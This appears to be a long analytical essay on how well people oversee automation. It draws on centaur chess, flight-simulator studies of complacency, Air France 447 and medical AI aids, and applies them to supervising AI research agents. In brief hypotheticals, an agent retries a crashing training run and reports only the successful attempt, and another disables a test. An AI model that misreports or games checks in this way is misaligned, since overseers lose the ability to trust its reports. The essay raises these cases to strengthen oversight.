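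They measured chess skill by Elo rating, which predicts the score between two players from the difference between their ratings. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, a player can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The players had an average rating just above 1,800, a club player's level, and their engines averaged 3,155. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but taken at face value, a typical player would score about one point in 2,400 games against the engine.

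The next table gives the effect of one extra rating point on the log-odds of winning or losing, as opposed to drawing.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Effect on winning | 0.0048 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.0001 (*p* = 0.80) | −0.0208 (*p* = 0.60) |
| Effect on losing | −0.0040 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.0009 (*p* = 0.04) | −0.0273 (*p* = 0.78) |

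An extra 100 rating points multiplied a player's odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6 in conventional chess but only about 1.01 in centaur chess, although stronger centaur players did lose slightly less often. The engine's rating made no measurable difference, perhaps because anyone could get a strong engine cheaply.

Engines improved these players' chess. When evaluated with a later version of Stockfish, their centaur games contained only 16% as many clearly bad moves as their conventional games. This is augmentation in the sense used earlier, and it is unsurprising given how much stronger the engines were than the players.

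Some players were still better centaurs than others. Krakowski and colleagues rated each player on earlier centaur results and found that a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. They then tested whether ordinary chess skill predicted winning. The coefficient was −0.0331 for centaur chess (*p* = 0.34, 905 observations) and −0.0602 for engine chess (*p* = 0.06, 84 observations). They conclude that the new skills are "unrelated, or even negatively related" to ordinary chess skill, but the evidence for a negative relationship comes only from engine chess and rests on very few games.

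The model behind those two coefficients also compares each player with the same player at other times, so it can show whether people became better centaurs as their own chess improved, but not whether grandmasters make worse centaurs than amateurs. The table above is better evidence on that question because it compares different players, and skill at ordinary chess hardly mattered there.

The mix of players also changed. Centaur players' average rating fell from 2,462 in 2005, close to grandmaster level, to 1,928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues think that strong players left because their skill no longer gave them an advantage. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and 10 of those had studied computing or data science. Only 6 of the 12 had an official chess rating, and those ratings averaged 1,994.

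### How the advantage faded

Nastasio (2018) writes in *Talking modern correspondence chess* that engines overtook the best humans in about 2005, the year of the tournament ZackS won. If Kasparov was right about that tournament, people could still improve an engine's play after engines had become the stronger players.

Human-computer teams, known as centaurs, did not keep their advantage over engines playing alone. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much benefit in adding a person to an engine. In 2017, the engine Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that year he still expected a centaur with the right operator to beat the strongest machines, and one tournament is too little evidence to prove him wrong.

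People had a better chance in correspondence chess, where they had far longer to think. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allowed players 50 days for every ten moves in its *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015. The ICCF lets players use engines, so its world championship is in effect a contest between centaurs.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he recalls that Hans Berliner won the 5th championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards needed only two wins. One came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other reportedly came from an opponent who left the tournament. On a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a player who looked at one decisive game found that the loser had given away a piece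 in a roughly equal position.

Records kept by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) show that decisive games had become rare. The percentages below are recalculated from the league's counts.

| World final | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 26th | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
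| 30th | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

The lower draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading, because one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games. The other sixteen players drew at least 116 of their 120 games against each other, or about 97%. Players on the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) had counted 55 draws in the 33rd final by late November 2023. One of them said it would be no surprise if the only win came from someone miscopying an engine's move.

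In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, Edwards reached a position that a specialist opening book had analysed. The book gave a line that won a pawn, and engines of the time rated it highly. But the resulting endgame was a draw because the defender could set up a blockade. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. As late as 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new move he had found himself and checked by computer.

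His game against Sergey Osipov in the world final, however, was a draw. Edwards had a four-step plan to force one of Black's pawns down the board, after which he expected to break through. Forcing the pawn to the second square in the plan took dozens of moves. He thought he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, but it didn't win. Edwards blames the draw on engines built on neural networks, which had become much stronger in the two years before he wrote. He thinks slow manoeuvring of this kind may be the main hope people have left.

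### Do people still add anything?

Some correspondence players think humans can still improve on an engine's play. They argue that an entrant who just let an engine run would score slightly below half against the best players, who know which lines deserve deeper analysis and where engines misjudge a position. The best players' knowledge is now more about how to analyse than about chess itself. A player on the US Chess forum added that a person, unlike an engine, can be much better after ten hours than after ten minutes.

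Sceptics can point out that the human player's plans seldom win games. If a move that no engine would have found leads to the same draw as the engine's move, the person's effort hasn't improved the team's score.

However, draws are weaker evidence against the human than they look, because better play on both sides produces more of them. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) contrasts the 1886 world championship match, in which 75% of games were decisive, with Magnus Carlsen's five matches, in which fewer than 25% of the slow games were. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, and *The future of chess* lists this as an open question. If it is a draw, two nearly perfect players will almost always draw, and even a perfect human partner could add very little to a nearly perfect engine.

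A small advantage would also be hard to detect. A centaur that beats an unassisted engine once in 50 games on average and draws the rest would finish a 16-game final without a win about 72% of the time (0.98^16). It would take roughly 200 games to distinguish its average score of 0.51 from an even 0.50.

No one has run a clean test, which would match a centaur against the same engine playing alone, with equal hardware and thinking time, over hundreds of games. Starting from slightly unbalanced positions would produce fewer draws. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that the human contribution at the top of correspondence chess is now too small to show up in tournament results, and it may be zero.

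### A limited period of complementarity

Chess suggests that complementarity is temporary. It seems to have continued after engines overtook the best players, but in fast freestyle play it had probably faded by 2017. In correspondence chess, according to Edwards, people could still find wins until around 2021.

How long such a period lasts should depend on the skill gap between the person and the machine and on how much room for improvement the task has. The person recognises fewer of the machine's errors as the gap widens, and there are fewer errors to recognise when there is less room for improvement. If a model gets 20 of 100 verdicts wrong and a reviewer can recognise half of those errors, the reviewer can correct at most 10 verdicts. If the model's successor gets 10 wrong and the reviewer can recognise only one of them, the reviewer can correct at most one verdict, and changing one right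 verdict to a wrong one would cancel that gain.

Chess engines moved far ahead of people while the quality of play approached its apparent limit, so we can't tell from chess which of these ended the period when human-computer teams beat engines alone. Alignment research has no such limit in sight, since nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably safe. But a human partner can help improve it only while they can still tell a better idea from a worse one.

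The gap may also widen much faster than it did in chess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the same phase in software may be brief. Anthropic estimates, as described earlier, that Claude's share of the company's AI research and development rose steeply over the next six months. By contrast, chess engines took decades to go from beating good amateurs to beating everyone.

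One objection to applying the chess results to research is that chess has a fixed goal and research does not. Krakowski and colleagues make this point about business, where people disagree about goals and sometimes change the rules, while machines need clear objectives. They also give the example of perfumers, some of whom still work alongside data scientists because a machine can't smell a fragrance and predict how people will feel about it. People in alignment research similarly have to decide what they want from AI systems and which risks they will accept.

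The reply is right about choosing goals, but that is only part of the work. Once a researcher has fixed the question and the metric, as Chen and colleagues did in the deception project, the rest looks much more like chess, and the human contribution to it could disappear quickly. Having the authority to set a goal also doesn't make someone good at judging whether an experiment serves it.

The findings on centaur skill also tentatively suggest that the best alignment researchers may not be the best at directing AI agents, so laboratories should test for that ability separately. Chess probably overstates the difference between the two skills, because engines could replace a player's knowledge of the game entirely, while a researcher's knowledge of the field still helps in choosing problems and spotting bad evidence.

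The point at which human help stops improving results would also be harder to notice in research than in chess. Chess players still argue about whether that point has come, even though every game has a result. A laboratory that never scores its agents without their human partners could keep letting people overrule them long after the corrections had begun to do more harm than good.

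## Why people stop checking automation that is usually right

A chess player who overrules a good engine too often makes the team worse, but people who supervise automation can also make the opposite mistake and let a wrong output through. Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias includes omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite other evidence against it. Much of the evidence on complacency and automation bias comes from simulated flights.

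### Attention moves to other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the system for malfunctions, and had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the program consistently caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

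People whose program had constant reliability noticed only about 33% of its misses, compared with 82% for people whose program's reliability kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught the misses very efficiently, and the program's reliability made no difference. They could monitor the program, but they neglected it when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

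Some of the people in the constant condition had a program that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Complacency can therefore develop even with mediocre automation, if its behaviour never changes enough to make people check it again.

A team with a less reliable program could even have caught more malfunctions. If users in both constant groups caught the same 33% of the malfunctions their program missed, the more reliable constant program and its user together caught about 92% (87.5% plus a third of the rest). The changing program caught only 72% on average by itself, but it and its more alert user together caught about 95%.

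Researchers who supervise AI agents are usually in the same position as the people who had to steer while monitoring the automation. They delegate experiments so that they can do other work, which then competes with the monitoring for their attention.

### Missed events and wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for omission and commission errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right.

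Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students with only the instruments responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

An overall average could hide this loss. Suppose an aid flags 94 of every 100 events, and people respond to all of those and to 59% of the other 6. They would handle about 97.5 events, slightly more than the 97 they would handle unaided. A laboratory that tracked only the total would see no problem, even though its staff had become much worse at catching what the aid missed.

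Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They explain these failures mainly in terms of attention, and only partly by too much trust in the machine. Some people look at an instrument reading that contradicts the machine and still don't take it in.

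A second person helps less than one might expect. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events the aid hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Two people who rely on the same aid tend to miss the same things. If each missed 41% of events independently, both would miss only about 17%. A laboratory that assigns two reviewers to the same AI-written summary may therefore gain little from the second.

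### Rare failures and poor feedback

People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear, even without automation. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

If the same pattern held for reviewing a machine's work, making the machine more accurate would still reduce the errors that reviewers miss, but proportionally less than it reduced the machine's errors. If half of all outputs contained an error and the reviewer missed 7% of them, 3.5% of outputs would contain a missed error. If 1% of outputs contained an error and the reviewer missed 30% of them, the figure would be 0.3%. The machine's errors would be 50 times rarer, but missed errors would be only about 12 times rarer.

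Many machines also give little sign of how close they are to failing. An autopilot can compensate for a growing fault until it reaches its limits and disconnects, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is already hard to control. A research agent could retry a crashing training run with different settings until one finishes, and report only that one. Its supervisor would see a normal result and have no reason to look further.

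When control returns to the person, they need time to work out what state the system is in, what the machine had been doing about it and what to do next. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing the system's current state and where it is heading. Someone who has been attending to other work has to rebuild that awareness, and in a cockpit they may have only seconds to do it.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

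A machine has a higher degree of automation (DOA) if it takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that a higher degree of automation helps in routine work but does more harm when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

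Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation by degree and then by outcome. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
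| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but rankings don't show how large the effects were. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure. All but four used students.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is fragile because the individual results imply that it comes from only two of the six experiments. If the figure is reliable, a model that organises experimental results would leave a researcher better prepared for its mistakes than one that also recommends conclusions.

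In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the trade-off among professionals. Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator with different degrees of automated support. The crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased, and neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed in the way the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in a power plant.

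Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation, which helped crews work through procedures, kept working throughout. A valve in the plant failed instead, and good support might well help a crew deal with that. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The crews' ratings of how far out of the loop automation had left them did follow the predicted pattern.

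The reply is persuasive about this experiment, but it doesn't show that the lumberjack effect occurs among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question. Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect because their automation often fails at random. Professionals can learn which situations a machine handles badly and watch it more closely in those situations.

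In AI-assisted research, a training run can go wrong while the monitoring model works properly. The researcher is then in the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation may help. If the monitoring model itself misses a bug, the lumberjack effect is the more relevant warning.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 is a standard example of what can happen when automation hands control back to people. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the crash in detail in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

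The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At about 2:02 the captain left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The co-pilot who was flying immediately said "I have the controls". The flight controls had also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

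He raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but then went back to identifying the fault. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

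The accident is weak evidence that pilots stop watching their instruments, because the crew took over at once and identified the loss of airspeed information within 11 seconds. They then failed to work out what was happening to the aircraft, so the accident is better evidence of slow recovery and poor feedback.

The pilots got no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. Instead they saw a series of messages about other systems, which BEA thinks added to their confusion. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The stall warning depended on valid speed readings, so it stopped when the stall became extreme enough to make them invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

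Automation bias may also have contributed. The flight director, which shows bars on the display for the pilot to follow, disappeared and came back. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to turn it off, but the crew never began that procedure. As the stall warning began, the bars were directing the pilot to raise the nose slightly. BEA considers it likely that he tried to follow them, and thinks they may have made him doubt the warning. It inferred this from the flight data and cockpit recording, since the pilot never said what he was following.

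Other causes had little to do with monitoring. The probes failed, the co-pilots never agreed on a plan, and neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but the session didn't include the many messages they saw that night.

BEA also questions the safety model's assumption that pilots would respond correctly to a stall within seconds, since they learn to recognise one early in training and may rarely encounter the approach to one again. A laboratory makes a similar assumption if it relies on researchers to step in when an automated monitor fails but never has them practise.

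### When checking is worth its cost

The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that a person who checks automation exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that somebody was complacent. To call someone complacent, one first has to say how much checking would have been enough.

Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss if nobody does and *c* is the cost of checking.

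Suppose an agent's experiment code has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and a 15-minute review would catch half of those errors. If the reviewer would lose 10 hours to a missed error, the review saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 hours on average, or three minutes. The review takes more time than it saves, so the reviewer should skip it.

But a published error may also mislead other researchers who build on the result or use it in a safety assessment. If the error would waste 1,000 hours across the whole field, the same check saves five hours on average, and it is worth doing whenever the loss would exceed 50 hours. Reviewers who consider only their own time will therefore skip many checks that the field needs, even if they aren't lazy and don't trust the agent too much. Telling them to be more careful won't change this calculation, but an employer could change it by paying for review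 time or holding reviewers accountable for errors found later.

Better models make it more tempting to skip checks. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a missed error would have to waste 500 hours, rather than 50, for checking to be worth the time. That threshold rises further if reviewers also get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer.

The 1% figure can understate the risk when an agent tries many methods and people keep only the best. The agents in the deception project described earlier produced 163 methods. Suppose each had a 1% chance of containing a bug that inflated its score enough to put it at the top of the ranking. The chance that the winning method was faulty would then be 1 − 0.99^163, or about 81%. The same quarter-hour check on the winner would save the reviewer 0.81 × 0.5 × 10, or about four hours, on average, even counting only the reviewer's own lost time.

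Reviewing all 163 methods would take about 41 hours. Reviewers with less time should start with the methods that scored highest, because a high score can be a sign of a bug. The deception project's code monitor and hidden benchmark offered some protection, but the hidden benchmark could still miss a bug in code shared by all the benchmarks.

### How people review AI output and agent-written code

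Recent studies suggest that people who use language models adjust how much they check. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, and those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't establish whether anyone had missed an error.

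Programmers with a stake in the result can check AI output closely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. This fits the calculation above, because developers who maintain a project will have to deal with its bugs later. They also knew the code well enough to recognise a bad change.

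Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users were moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Without them, the rise in automatic approval would look like growing complacency. The change may be a sensible way to use limited attention, since a person who approves hundreds of harmless actions is likely to stop reading them. It could also be riskier, because a watcher has to notice a problem without being asked about it. We can't tell from these figures whether it was riskier, because they don't include the number of harmful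 actions that each group let through.

### What keeps people checking

The right remedy depends on why people missed the error. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "overreliance" because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. For example, a warning not to trust the machine would do little to help someone who trusts it only moderately but misses errors because they have three other tasks to do.

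People seem to check an automated aid more when they have experienced its failures than when they have only been told about them. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced failures later looked up more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, but still not all of it. The experiment was small, and it is better evidence that such training increases checking than that it prevents wrong decisions.

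Training may also help with only one kind of error. In Skitka's experiment with crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). This makes sense, because wrong advice gives a reviewer something to question, but nothing prompts them to remember the training when a monitor fails to flag a bug.

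Planted errors address this problem by giving people more to find. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners afterwards whether they caught them. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the number of rare targets people later missed in laboratory searches. The 1993 flight experiment also supports the idea, since people watched more closely when the program's reliability kept changing.

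Planting bugs in agent-written code could therefore keep reviewers alert, as well as measure how many they catch (the *d* in the calculation above). But people report targets more readily when targets are frequent, so reviewers might also reject more sound code. The planted bugs would also have to resemble the agents' real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to look for the wrong things. Someone must remove every planted bug before the code is used.

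Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 participants, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. In one version people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they had to ask for it, and in a third they had to wait for it. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

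Before opening the agent's report, someone reviewing an experiment could write down what result they expect, what would surprise them, and which bug would most easily produce a false success. This commits them to an answer without redoing the experiment. The extra time raises *c*, so the practice is best kept for results that other people will rely on. It also helps only reviewers who know enough to form a useful expectation.

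Evidence is mixed on whether making people accountable reduces automation errors. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

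## What medical decision aids show about advising experts and dividing cases

Hospitals use diagnostic software in two main ways. It can advise a doctor, who sees its output and then decides. It can also divide the work with doctors, either by sorting cases so that they read some more closely than others, or by acting as a separate reader whose verdict they don't see. Advice has often helped less than the software's accuracy would suggest, while dividing the work has produced some of the best results for AI in medicine.

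### Radiologists who see an AI's estimate

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, or both. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

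The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's but didn't become more accurate on average. Clinical history helped them a little, so they could use information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the AI's estimate fell in the uncertain middle range.

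Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. The model that best fitted their behaviour was

log-odds after advice = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its estimate minus the log-odds of the abnormality's overall frequency. If the two readings were independent, both weights should be 1.

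Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI also says 30%. With the weights above, the radiologist moves to about 40%. If the AI reacted to the same shadow, it added no information and the correct estimate is still 30%. If it picked up separate evidence, the correct estimate is about 62%. By using the same weights in both cases, the radiologist relies on the AI too much in the first and too little in the second.

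This explains how advice can make an expert less accurate. An expert who only underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, but one who also ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction. The researchers estimated that this risk applied to 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, and advice did increase errors in those cases.

Other studies had similar results. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that they give the AI too little weight. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement among either junior or senior radiologists who had AI assistance.

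It is hard to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI assistance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict the effect. In the larger sample, Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of radiologists improved with AI. To learn which of its reviewers an AI assistant helps, a laboratory would probably have to test them with and without it, since seniority may be a poor guide.

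### When the advice is wrong

Experience does offer some protection against wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

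| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the danger in ordinary practice. The first column shows scores with correct advice, which were probably higher than the radiologists would have achieved alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong.

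A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that false AI marks misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Nine readers looked at brain scans, on some of which an AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when the marks were hidden, but only 23% when they were shown. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the result for very experienced readers is uncertain.

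A decision aid can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI. This is the same omission error as in the flight experiments, made here by trained professionals doing their usual task.

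The problem may have more to do with advice than with machines. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written entirely by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

Advice can still work well when people can check it quickly. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, software that marked possible growths on the live video during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor can look at the marked spot straight away. (A later section covers the effect on endoscopists' own skill.) A reviewer can also quickly check a monitor's warning if it points to the exact line where an agent disabled a test, but a verdict that an experiment's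 conclusion is unsound may take hours to check.

### Doctors with language models

Language models usually give the kind of advice that takes longer to check. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

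GPT-4 is now an old model, but the trial is a clear example of people failing to benefit from a more accurate adviser. The trial didn't measure why, but the doctors may have asked poor questions, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. Another possible explanation, from Sánchez, is that checking a model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors could not easily tell when to accept it.

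Later trials changed how doctors and models worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had a doctor and a language model assess each case separately. The model then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each view. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The redesigned process achieved augmentation but showed no sign of complementarity.

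Training users may not protect them from a model's mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Half could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, while the other half got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

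The most encouraging result for language-model advice comes from routine care. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool used a model from OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, to read clinicians' notes during visits and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at red signals before continuing. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patient outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

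Unlike the doctors in Goh's trial, Penda's clinicians did not have to decide when to consult the model or what to ask it. They formed their own view first, and the model interrupted only when it found a possible problem. But the two studies also differed in the model, the setting and the difficulty of the cases, so the comparison can't show that the interface caused the difference in results.

### Why people ignore alarms

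A tool that interrupts people has to do so sparingly, but hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous doses or drug combinations often interrupts them too much. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts.

Overriding an alert is sometimes the correct decision. If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, a perfect doctor would override exactly those. We can't tell from the override rate alone whether doctors are filtering alerts sensibly or underusing them, because that also depends on whether the alerts they ignored were right.

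False alarms are common whenever a system searches for something rare. Sánchez reports on an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. The system caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alarm for 83% of patients without sepsis. If 66 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises about 22 correct alarms and 159 false ones, so about 12% of its alarms are correct.

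A nurse or doctor who investigates such alarms usually finds nothing and loses time. Ignoring an alarm saves that time and usually does no harm, so staff learn to ignore them. The harm from ignoring a correct alarm may appear much later, or on another ward. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, each false alarm lowers people's estimate of *p*, the chance that something is wrong. Eventually they stop checking even the alarms that are worth checking.

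The same person may therefore ignore a monitor's alarms and still assume nothing is wrong when it raises none. In the sepsis example, that person would dismiss most of the 22 correct alarms and assume that the 44 patients the system missed were fine.

### Sorting mammograms

Breast screening provides the best evidence on dividing cases. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, but only about 5 or 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend a lot of time on normal images.

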